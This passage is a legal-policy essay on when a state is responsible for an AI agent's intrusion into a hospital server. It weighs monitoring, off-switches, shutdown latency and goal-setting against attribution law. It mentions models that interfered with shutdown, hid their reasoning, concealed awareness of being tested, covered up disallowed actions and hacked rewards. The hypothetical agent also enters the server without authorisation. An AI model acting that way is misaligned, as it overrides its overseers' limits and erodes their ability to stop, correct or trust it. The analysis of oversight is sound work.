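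The guarantee is about the long-run rate and does not cover any single act. It also requires the system to learn afterwards which actions were harmful, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An operator that kept its agent to a 5% target could show that it had managed the agent's activity in general, which resembles overall control. It could not show from that alone that anyone had controlled the entry into the hospital, because the entry might be one of the acts the target allows for. (How well people can interrupt an agent in practice is a separate question.)

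### Long tasks

Most of these experiments were short. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, Zhang and colleagues used single questions with known answers, and the conversations in the adviser study ended after about ten turns. The longest runs were text adventure games of 100 steps. Overman and Bayati came close to their targets in these games, but they used models as overseers and another model to identify the ethical violations. None of these experiments tested whether a person can follow a more capable agent through hundreds of real actions. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that the available studies of agents are hard to compare because they use different tasks and assume different threats.

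People probably cannot review everything an agent does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) concludes that reviewers cannot audit every step of a hundred-action plan, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) warns that the volume and complexity of an agent's activity can exceed what users can follow. Software can read the whole record, but it is unclear how well it would work against an agent that had learned to deceive it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested its verifier on faults the researchers had inserted, and cautions that text an agent writes to sway the verifier could still mislead it.

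Accuracy on isolated acts also may not carry over to long runs. The 95% example assumed independent errors, but an overseer who doesn't recognise a technique will probably misjudge it every time the agent uses it. Agents may not fail at a steady rate either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes signs of trouble that come in bursts, and agents that tend either to stay coherent or to lose coherence completely. It finds no validated general theory of how performance declines over long tasks.

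An overseer could judge every act correctly and still miss what the agent was doing. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that call the right tool with plausible arguments at each step while the run as a whole drifts from the task the user authorised. The ministry's agent might look up an address, test a connection, try a password it had found in the attacker's files and list a directory, and each step could pass as ordinary tracing work.

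One proposed remedy is to have people approve an agent's intermediate goals instead of its individual acts. This would help the ministry if the plan listed "enter the hospital's server" as a separate goal. If the plan only listed "trace the attack", an official could approve it without realising it involved a hospital.

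## Does monitoring amount to control?

Even an analyst who could follow everything the ministry's agent did would not control it just by watching. Under Article 8, an outsider's conduct is attributable to a state only if the outsider acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructing or directing an agent means telling it what to do, and controlling it means being able to change what happens. An analyst who only watches does neither, and the agent would have entered the hospital's server at the same time and by the same route if he had been absent.

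Monitoring an operation is only evidence of controlling it. People tend to confuse the two because those who control an operation nearly always monitor it as well. A commander who directs a raid wants reports from it, so a court that finds regular reports may reasonably suspect that whoever received them was also giving orders. But a claimant still has to show that someone gave those orders.

### An analyst who can only read

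Monitoring matters most when someone outside the ministry runs the agent. If officials run it themselves, its acts are probably attributable to the state whether or not anyone was watching. Suppose a private contractor with no public powers runs the agent and sends the ministry a live copy of every log. The ministry's analyst reads and understands all the logs. At 2:10 a.m. he sees the agent connect to the hospital, but he has no way to stop or redirect it.

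To prove effective control, a claimant would have to show that an official chose the hospital or guided the entry, and none did. Overall control would not be much easier to prove, even if a court were willing to apply it to software. The ministry pays for the agent, but it would also have to help plan the agent's general activity, and reading about that activity does not count as helping to plan it. Similarly, in the Srebrenica case, evidence that Belgrade had known of the intended attack on the town did not make the killings attributable to Serbia.

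The answer would change if the analyst acted on what he read. If he called the contractor and said the agent should follow the trail to the hospital, that would be direction. Even his silence could count if the ministry and the contractor had agreed that the agent would go ahead with anything he didn't object to. He could then block the agent, which is more than monitoring.

### What Iran knew

The best authority on knowledge without control is a judgment of the International Court of Justice (1980) about the United States embassy in Tehran. Militants overran the embassy on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The embassy repeatedly called for help during the roughly three-hour attack, but no police, soldiers or officials tried to stop the militants. The Court found that the Iranian authorities were fully aware that they needed to act and had the means to do so.

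The Court nevertheless held that the attack itself was not Iran's act. The militants had no official status, and there was not enough evidence that any Iranian authority had charged them with carrying out "a specific operation". Three days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the Court declined to read such a general appeal as permission to seize the embassy. Khomeini reportedly telephoned the militants on the evening of the attack to congratulate them, but this did not change the fact that they had begun it independently.

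Iran was in a worse position than the analyst, because it could have intervened, and its knowledge still did not make the attack its own. (The knowledge did put Iran in breach of its separate duty to protect the embassy.)

The legal position changed over the next two weeks. On 5 November Iran's foreign minister told a press conference that the government endorsed what the students had done. Khomeini also publicly approved of it, and forbade officials to meet the envoys President Carter had sent to negotiate. On 17 November he decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The International Court of Justice held that this approval, together with "the decision to perpetuate" the situation, made the continuing occupation an act of Iran and the militants agents of the state.

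Militants had also invaded the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, and on 6 November Khomeini instructed them to leave as soon as possible. This made his inaction at the embassy look like a choice, and the Court thought his refusal to give the same order there was more significant because of it.

### Has the ministry adopted the intrusion?

Article 11 turns the Tehran ruling into a general rule. Conduct that was not the state's becomes the state's if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The state must do both clearly and unequivocally, but a court can infer this from the state's actions or words. The drafters wanted to exclude mere support or endorsement, because governments often approve of other people's acts without meaning to take responsibility for them.

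If the ministry sees the intrusion and keeps the agent running, whether it has adopted the intrusion depends on what it continues. Suppose the agent spent four minutes in the hospital's server and left before anyone read the log. If officials then leave the agent on its ordinary defensive work, they continue the deployment but not the intrusion, which is already over. They have probably done no more than tolerate a wrong.

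Now suppose the agent still has access to the server, and officials decide to leave it there until it has identified the attacker. This is much closer to Khomeini's decree, because the officials know about a continuing wrong, could end it, and are using it for their own purposes. A court could well find that they had adopted the intrusion. From then on they would also be deciding what the agent did at the hospital, so a claimant might be able to rely on Article 8 too.

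The capture of Adolf Eichmann suggests a harder case. In 1960, a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that her government was complicit. They may have been acting on Israel's instructions, but even if that is in doubt, Israel's later conduct could make the capture attributable to it. Similarly, the ministry might deplore the intrusion but use files the agent had copied from the hospital. That would be some evidence that the ministry had adopted the intrusion, but weaker evidence than in Eichmann's case, because Israel had to keep holding Eichmann to try him, while the ministry can use a file long after the agent has left the server.

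The claim would be stronger if the intrusions were repeated. Ignoring one intrusion looks like toleration, but if the log shows the agent entering strangers' servers every week and the ministry keeps renewing the contract, the ministry's silence begins to look like a policy. It would look even more like one if the ministry had made the contractor withdraw the agent from a bank's server but not from the hospital's, much as Khomeini cleared the consulate but not the embassy. Even so, a policy of not objecting falls somewhat short of acknowledging the acts as one's own, and adoption must be unequivocal, which favours the ministry.

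Adopting an act by letting it continue also requires some power to stop it. The analyst who can only read the logs can't decide whether the intrusion continues, so he can't adopt it this way. The ministry could still adopt it in other ways, such as by announcing that it considers the intrusion its own operation. An analyst on the night shift probably couldn't do this on the state's behalf. In Tehran, the approval came from the country's leader and numerous other authorities.

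If the ministry did adopt the intrusion, it might be responsible for it from the start. In the Lighthouses arbitration, the tribunal held Greece liable for a breach of contract that Crete had begun while it was still an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, partly because Greece had endorsed the breach and continued it after acquiring the island. On that approach, an unqualified adoption would cover the agent's first connection to the hospital as well as whatever it did after officials read the log. The ministry could also adopt only part of the intrusion, such as the entry but not the copying of patient records.

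### How much do people notice?

All of this assumes that someone at the ministry realised what the agent was doing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice a problem in an agent's work. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and an AI coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's first solution was correct. In two, it failed the checks that every solution had to pass, and a comment pointed out the error. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

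They distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. (It has no connection with the effective control test.)

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking, and the table shows what it achieved.

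| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants had evidence of this kind in front of them but didn't see what it meant.

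Skill made some difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, but one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Those 11 cases came from six participants, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

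The study is a limited guide to the ministry's case. Participants reviewed short pieces of finished code with planted defects, and one said the tasks had felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. A security analyst might take more care when a hospital is involved. But the results are a good reason not to assume that the analyst knew something just because he had access to it. Records that he opened the relevant log entry and ran a search on the address would establish behavioural oversight, while his testimony that he checked everything carefully would establish perceived oversight. In either case, he may still not have realised that the address belonged to a hospital.

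In the Tehran case, the International Court of Justice could rely on the embassy's calls for help to show that Iran knew it had to act. A complaint from the hospital would likewise show that the ministry knew it had to act, since its officials could then hardly claim to have misread the log.

### What automated monitors read

People can't review everything an agent does, so developers increasingly use software to monitor it. A monitor can read the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the machines it connects to, and its written reasoning, which is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Some monitors read the model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it runs.

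OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's own agents. Probes of the model's internal activity come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, with the aim of intervening before an incident escalates. The design separates detection from intervention, which is also the distinction that matters for attribution. A company could build all the automated layers and still have nobody on duty to respond.

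A record of actions would show that the agent connected to the hospital, but often not why. Written reasoning might explain why, but it may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that models will do more of their thinking outside the text they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

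A model's internal activity may contain what its text leaves out, but someone has to translate it into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description has probably preserved much of the information. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

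These descriptions are more like expert opinion than a recording. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity, so Anthropic evidently doesn't regard these monitors as finished.

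Even a perfectly reliable monitor would not give the ministry control of the agent. The monitor might show that the agent had picked the hospital by itself, which would help the ministry, or that the agent was following an official's suggestion, which would help the claimant. Automated monitoring also complicates the question of what the ministry knew. If the software flagged the intrusion and no official opened the alert, the ministry did not know about the intrusion as the Iranian authorities knew about the attack on the embassy. The unread alert would be better evidence that the ministry should have known than that it did.

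### Live monitoring and old logs

Live monitoring can support direction. An analyst who sees the agent reach the hospital's login page could tell it to continue or to try elsewhere, if he has a way to send it instructions. Those instructions would be the direction, but he could hardly give sensible ones without seeing where the agent was. If he only reads the log the next morning, after the intrusion is over, he can no longer direct it. The log can then only help to prove what happened, including whether anyone else directed the agent during the intrusion.

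Whether monitoring is live in this sense depends on the speed of the agent as well as the speed of the feed. A ten-minute delay hardly matters if the agent spends all night in the hospital's server, but it is far too long if the agent leaves after forty seconds. A claimant arguing that the ministry directed the agent through its monitoring would therefore have to show that the information reached someone able to respond in time.

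Old logs can be very good evidence. Lindsey describes a growing need for forensic investigation after incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its surroundings influenced it. For the hospital's government, such an investigation might reveal that the agent had acted on an official's remark. The attribution would then rest on the official's remark in June, not on the investigation that uncovered it in August.

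Old logs can also lead to adoption, if officials learn from them that the agent still has access to the hospital and decide to keep that access. But adoption again depends on the decision, and someone who reads the logs without any power over the agent cannot make it. Regulators are often in that position. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that existing mechanisms for intermittent oversight do not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or to intervene in what the agents do. An inspector who examined the ministry's logs once a quarter might learn more about the intrusion than anyone at the ministry knew, without having controlled it.

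## Does the power to stop an agent amount to control?

Suppose the private contractor still runs the agent, but a ministry official now has a switch that can halt it at any moment. He did not use it while the agent was inside the hospital's server. Nobody at the ministry chose the hospital or told the agent to go in. Some areas of law treat the power to stop something as a form of control, but they developed for rather different situations.

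### Where the law counts the power to stop

The most relevant authority is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, edited by Schmitt. Under the manual, a state has effective control of a non-state actor's cyber operation when the state determines "the execution and course of the specific operation". Effective control includes both the ability to cause the operation's activities and the ability to order those under way to stop. *Treaty-Following AI* relies on this passage but lists the two abilities as alternatives, so the ability to order a halt would seem to be enough.

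The Manual's wording gives limited support to the idea that the power to stop an agent amounts to control. It first requires the state to determine the operation's course, and then names the ability to start activities together with the ability to stop them. An official who can halt an agent but cannot set it to work has only one of these abilities. The experts were also trying to restate existing law on human hackers, and their text doesn't bind any court. If it went further than the Nicaragua judgment, a court would probably follow the judgment.

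In the Srebrenica cases, Dutch courts gave more weight to the power to prevent. On 13 July 1995, the Dutch battalion of the UN peacekeeping force made refugees leave its base. According to SENSE Centar, Dutch soldiers had already witnessed the abuse and killing of men outside. Rizo Mustafić, an electrician at the base, and relatives of Hasan Nuhanović were among those made to leave. Bosnian Serb forces killed them, and the families sued the Netherlands, which argued that the battalion's conduct was attributable only to the UN.

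In 2011 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that attribution depended on who had effective control over the relevant conduct, as *Chapter VIII. Decisions of national tribunals* records. The court asked whether the UN or the Netherlands had given a specific instruction and, if neither had, whether either had the power to prevent the soldiers' conduct. It found that the Dutch government had that power, because the battalion would have obeyed an order to keep the men on the base. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) upheld the result. According to the Nuhanović Foundation, the judges looked for factual control over the specific conduct and noted that the Netherlands had kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over the battalion. They also accepted that the UN and the Netherlands could both have effective control of the same act, according to the International Crimes Database's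 *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*.

These rulings support treating an unused power as control, but they concern soldiers whom a state had lent to an international organisation. The soldiers were organs of the Dutch state before they went to Bosnia, so their conduct was bound to be attributable to the Netherlands, the UN or both. The power to prevent the conduct helped the courts choose between them. Under Article 8, the conduct may also be attributable to no state at all, and a test that works for choosing between two public bodies may be too loose for deciding whether private conduct counts as a state's. The Dutch government had also taken part in the decisions about the evacuation, so it had done more than hold an unused power. The cases would be a better guide if the ministry lent its own agent to an international organisation and both could halt it.

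Command responsibility, the criminal-law test for commanders, also depends on the power to stop. *Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) explains that the accused must have been the superior of the people who committed the crimes, must have known or had reason to know of the crimes, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. A person counts as a superior only if they had the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Influence alone is not enough, and formal authority may not be enough if it was ineffective in practice.

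The official with the switch might well have such an ability. But the rule is meant to hold individuals accountable for neglecting their duty, and on the usual view the commander is guilty of his own failure, not of committing the killings. Applied to states, this reasoning supports a claim that the ministry failed to prevent the intrusion, but it doesn't show that the intrusion was the ministry's act.

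Another criminal law doctrine that seems to suit software applies to leaders who commit crimes through an organisation. Rikhof and Cocan explain that the leader must control a hierarchical organisation whose members comply almost automatically with orders. An agent that always obeys a halt command would be at least as compliant. However, the doctrine covers crimes that a leader's orders set in motion, and the ministry gave no order about the hospital.

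### A switch that nobody used

The simplest objection is that an unused switch contributed nothing to the agent's choice of the hospital. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are separate standards. If so, a power to stop the agent can only be relevant to control, because an official who does nothing has neither instructed nor directed the agent. In the Nicaragua case, the power to end American aid was only a potential for control, which was not enough.

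The Tehran case is also hard to reconcile with the view that the power to stop an agent amounts to control, because Iran could have stopped the attack on the embassy and the attack was still not its act. One can answer that Iran's power was the ordinary power of a government over people on its territory. If that counted as control, every burglary the police could have prevented would be attributable to the state. The ministry's switch is more specific because it applies to one agent that does the ministry's work.

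Retained authority can matter a good deal when it is broad enough. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) imagine a state that sets up a team of government institutions and a private security company to manage a cyber emergency, and keeps full authority over what the team does. They think the team could be a state organ even if national law gave it no status. But full authority includes the power to decide what happens next, which an off switch does not provide.

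*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state's ability to constrain and stop an AI agent gives it a legally valid form of effective control, though a different kind from the control it has over people. A state influences a militia mostly through later consequences, such as cutting off supplies to fighters who disobey. This can deter the fighters, but the state usually has no physical means of halting them in the middle of an act. An agent, by contrast, can run within technical limits and be shut down with a kill switch.

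The analogy with American aid is weaker because a switch works faster. Ending aid would have weakened the contras over months, while a switch can stop a single intrusion at once. But the official still did not use the switch, and it could only have kept the agent out of the hospital, not directed it to enter.

The argument for control is much stronger if the official watched the intrusion and decided to let it continue. A court could reasonably find that the official controlled the intrusion from then on, but it could hardly say the same of the entry, which had already happened.

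A switch does even less to establish overall control, because that test requires a role in planning or coordinating general activity. Regular use might change this. If the ministry halted the agent whenever it approached an ally's networks and at no other time, the ministry would be deciding which operations took place, which begins to look like coordination.

### When does an agent have reason to accept being stopped?

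The ministry has the power to stop the agent only if the agent would in fact stop. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when an agent would have reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, an agent is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to halt it. A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and halts it if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], the average of U after replacing every negative value with zero. Without the human, the agent has to rely on its average estimate, so the best it can expect is max(E[U],0). The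 gain from deferring is

E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0),

which is never negative. It is zero when the agent is already certain whether U is positive or negative.

Suppose the agent thinks entering a server has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the ministry and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so on its own the agent would do best to switch itself off and get 0. If it defers, the official allows the good entry and halts the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, a gain of 6 over switching off.

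But officials make mistakes. If the official decides wrongly with probability e, whether the entry is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. With a 10% error rate, that is 4.6. Above an error rate of about 43%, the value is negative, and the agent should switch itself off instead of deferring.

The danger arises when the agent is more confident that the entry is good. The table varies only this confidence and holds the payoffs fixed.

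| Agent's estimate that the entry is good | Best choice without the official | Value of that choice | Value of deferring to a perfect official | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switch itself off | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | Act | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | Act | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An official who is right 95% of the time would be good enough for the first two agents, but the third would do better, by its own estimate, to act without waiting. If that estimate is wrong and the true chance is only 60%, the third agent will act when it should have asked.

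The game also assumes that the agent wants what the human wants. An agent trained to finish its tasks may care less about the official's judgment, and then its uncertainty about U gives it no reason to wait. A switch on the servers doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to be stopped, but the agent might find a way around it. A claimant who argues that the ministry could have stopped the agent may therefore have to prove that the switch would have worked.

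### Thirty-five seconds

Even a reliable off switch takes time to work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the same figure in its account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

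The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains why a job doesn't stop immediately. When a monitor flags a job, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the serving software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The software caches these permissions, so up to 35 seconds can pass before the job stops completely. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it.

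The 35 seconds start only after a decision. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI's teams had 30 minutes to confirm that an alert was false before the company halted the process. An agent could do a great deal in that time. Some halts need no human decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. But Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert that failed to produce the expected stop.

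A harm such as deleting a folder of patient records might take only five seconds. If an official decided to intervene the instant the deletion began, and the halt took the full 35 seconds, the records would have been gone for 30 seconds when the agent stopped. To save any of them, he would have had to decide before the deletion began, based on a guess about what the agent would do. A halt also doesn't undo what the agent has done, and stopping a model's output may not stop a program the agent has already installed on the hospital's server.

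Defensive agents may be faster still. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid under attack, where a system may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. People approve the system's limits in advance but not its individual responses. Fully agentic defence of this kind remains largely conceptual or at an early stage, and fixed rules and human oversight tightly constrain the software in most deployments.

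Boutin considers the override in automatic air defence meaningless. The same view would apply to the ministry's switch if the agent's act was over in five seconds, because the official could then stop only what the agent did next. The length of the act should therefore matter more than how good the switch is, much as a commander's practical ability matters more than his rank.

### Stepping in at the right moment

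An official who has enough time still has to know when to act. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with AI supervisors watching AI agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. The agents handled tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor either let the agent proceed or substituted another action. The supervisor could step in only once per run, and nobody told it whether the run would succeed.

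Canale and Soulis used 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. After an intervention, the original agent continued by itself five times from that point. They compared its success rate with that of five continuations from its original action, to exclude cases where it would have recovered anyway. The net score covers all 87 runs and deducts five points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Net score, in percentage points | Gain in success on the 62 failing runs | False alarms on the 25 good runs |
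|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 |

The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs. They had more trouble choosing the right moment and the right correction. Across the five supervisors, about one good run in seven set off a false alarm, but these did little damage because the agents usually finished the task anyway.

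GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score here, but it was much better at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. When it saw a whole failed run and could choose where to correct it, it raised the agent's success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference. Still, given GPT-6.1 Sol's result, an expert explanation of the intrusion from the ministry's staff the next morning would not show that they could have prevented it during the night.

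The supervisors had an easier job than the ministry in some ways. The simulation waited for them to decide, and the two best supervisors wrote the most before each decision, roughly six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. That would be hard to find time for during a live intrusion. The agents were also making honest mistakes, not trying to evade anyone. But a supervisor had to find an action that rescued the whole task, while an official who wants to keep an agent out of a hospital only has to say no.

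### Approval, veto and emergency halt

"The power to stop" can describe quite different arrangements, and the legal result depends mainly on what happens if the official does nothing.

If the official must approve each act, the agent waits for his answer. Once he approves the connection to the hospital's server, a claimant can point to a named official's decision to allow the wrongful act itself. That approval is very close to an instruction, and probably enough under Article 8 even if he gave it carelessly. If he approved only "connect to this address" without knowing whose address it was, he still authorised the connection.

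But approving every act takes a lot of human time and removes much of the reason for using an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A compromise is to require approval only for the most serious acts. In the grid example, Yazdinejad and colleagues note that current practice lets software block traffic or isolate part of a network, but not change safety-critical protection settings without human authorisation. The ministry could require approval before the agent enters any machine that belongs to someone else. The agent would then have had to ask before entering the hospital's server, provided it recognised that the server wasn't the ministry's.

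When an official can veto an agent's actions during the run, the agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless he objects. His silence can amount to direction or control of the entry, but only if he saw the announcement, understood it and had time to respond. If the agent gave him two seconds to object at three in the morning, his silence is not evidence of what he wanted.

With an emergency halt, the agent keeps acting until someone intervenes, and it need not report what it does. An unused halt is therefore weak evidence of control over any particular act. The official in the example had this kind of power, and if he learned of the intrusion only after it had ended, he controlled no part of it.

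## Does setting an agent's goals amount to control?

An official may set an agent's goal without ever reading its log or being able to switch it off. If setting that goal amounted to an instruction to enter the hospital's server, a claimant relying on Article 8 would not have to show that anyone controlled the agent that night.

Suppose the private contractor still runs the agent, but the ministry sets its goals. An official could do this by typing a task, supplying written principles, or choosing the reward (the score developers use to adjust a model in training). Each might be an instruction in some sense, but the claimant needs an instruction that relates to the hospital.

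### Tasks, principles and rewards

A typed task comes closest to what the drafters of Article 8 had in mind. The United Nations text of their commentary includes the example of private people whom a state instructs "to carry out particular missions abroad". If the official types "log in to the machine at this address and copy its connection records", he has ordered a particular operation, even if he never checked whose machine it was. If he types "find out where the attacks come from", he has set a general aim. That still goes further than Khomeini's general appeal to students before the seizure of the embassy in Tehran, because the ministry gave the task to one agent and was paying for the work. But the ministry told the agent only to trace the attacks, so the claimant would have to show that tracing included the entry.

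Some tasks cover a target without naming it. "Search every machine the attackers passed through" includes the hospital's server if the attackers used it, and a court should probably treat it as an instruction to enter that server. A task's literal wording can also cover more than the official meant. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". If an official asked it to delete old files, he ordered a deletion, and the agent was mistaken only about which files to delete.

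Written principles are standing rules that apply to every task. Anthropic trains its models towards a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar one called the Model Spec. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their operators' instructions except where that would violate a chosen treaty. Principles like these limit how an agent may work but don't give it a task or target, so they will more often help the ministry than the claimant. If the agent's principles ruled out entering foreign systems, the ministry could argue that the agent had acted against the ministry's stated wishes. Buying a particular model is weaker evidence. The article mentions Defense Llama, a model that Scale AI marketed as trained on data that included the norms of the law of war. A government that bought it could say it had wanted lawful conduct, but not that it had ensured it.

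Rewards are the hardest to fit into Article 8. Like other training signals from overseers, they shape the agent before the operation begins, and the deployed agent may never see them. In ordinary speech, instructing someone means telling them what to do, which a score doesn't do. But the test in Article 8 is whether someone was "in fact" acting on a state's instructions, and developers who want a model to do something reliably will often train it to do so. A court that looked only at words could overlook this use of training.

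An operator's instructions can also conflict with what it rewards. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sets out several prompts for coding tasks in which a model might cheat the program that grades it. One asks the model to cheat whenever it can, one makes passing the grader its only goal, and others forbid cheating. Since the developer writes the prompt separately from the grader, the prompt can forbid cheating while the grader still gives full marks for it. If the ministry likewise forbade intrusions but rewarded them, the prohibition would be poor evidence of what it had really asked for.

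### The manual for the contras

The closest precedent for general guidance is *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*, a manual that the CIA supplied in 1983 to the FDN, the contra force that the United States largely financed and organised. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, describes the manual in detail. Much of it was about winning people over, and it expressly discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians. But it also offered a justification for shooting a citizen who tried to leave a town, advised fighters to "neutralize" judges and police officers in front of an assembled population, and suggested hiring professional criminals for certain "jobs".

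Senior officials seem to have paid little attention to the manual for the contras. According to press reports, a low-level contract employee wrote it. A congressional committee found that most CIA officials learned about it from the news, and blamed negligence, not an intent to break the law. The manual was originally meant to moderate the contras' behaviour. About 2,000 copies went to members of the FDN, though Edgar Chamorro, the former FDN leader, said he had arranged for some pages to be torn out and replaced. According to one press report, he said the manual was used to train dozens of guerrilla leaders; according to another, he said "people did not read it".

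The International Court of Justice held that the United States had encouraged violations of the basic protections that the Geneva Conventions give people in any armed conflict. It found that such violations were likely or foreseeable when the CIA issued the manual, because the people responsible for it already knew of allegations that the contras were mistreating civilians. The Court's summary, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, records a vote of fourteen to one on the finding of encouragement. In the same paragraph, the judges found no basis for treating any resulting acts of the contras as acts of the United States.

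The Court didn't explain separately why the manual was not an instruction, but the manual's wording suggests a reason. The passage about judges began "It is possible to neutralize" and listed kinds of official rather than particular people. A contra commander still had to decide whether to kill anyone, and whom. By contrast, an agent ordered to search every machine the attackers used has to identify the machines, but the official has already decided that it should search them.

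### How far does training resemble the manual?

A reward, like the manual, is general and comes in advance, and it may influence thousands of copies of a model whose individual acts nobody has planned. If the ministry chose a reward that favoured intrusions, it might be responsible for that choice even if the intrusions were not its acts. Test reports of an agent crossing boundaries would warn the ministry of the risk, as the allegations against the contras warned the CIA. Good intentions wouldn't help much, since the CIA's wish to moderate the contras did not excuse the manual. But the Court relied on a duty not to encourage violations in armed conflict, and the hospital's government would need to find a comparable duty that applied in peacetime.

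The main difference is that a contra commander could ignore the manual. Chamorro reported that some preferred to win civilians' loyalty by intimidation, contrary to its advice. A model in training has no such choice, because training changes the numbers that produce its behaviour. The developer can then test the model and train it again if the behaviour is still wrong. This influence is much more direct than the CIA's was through the manual, and "encouragement" seems too weak a word for it.

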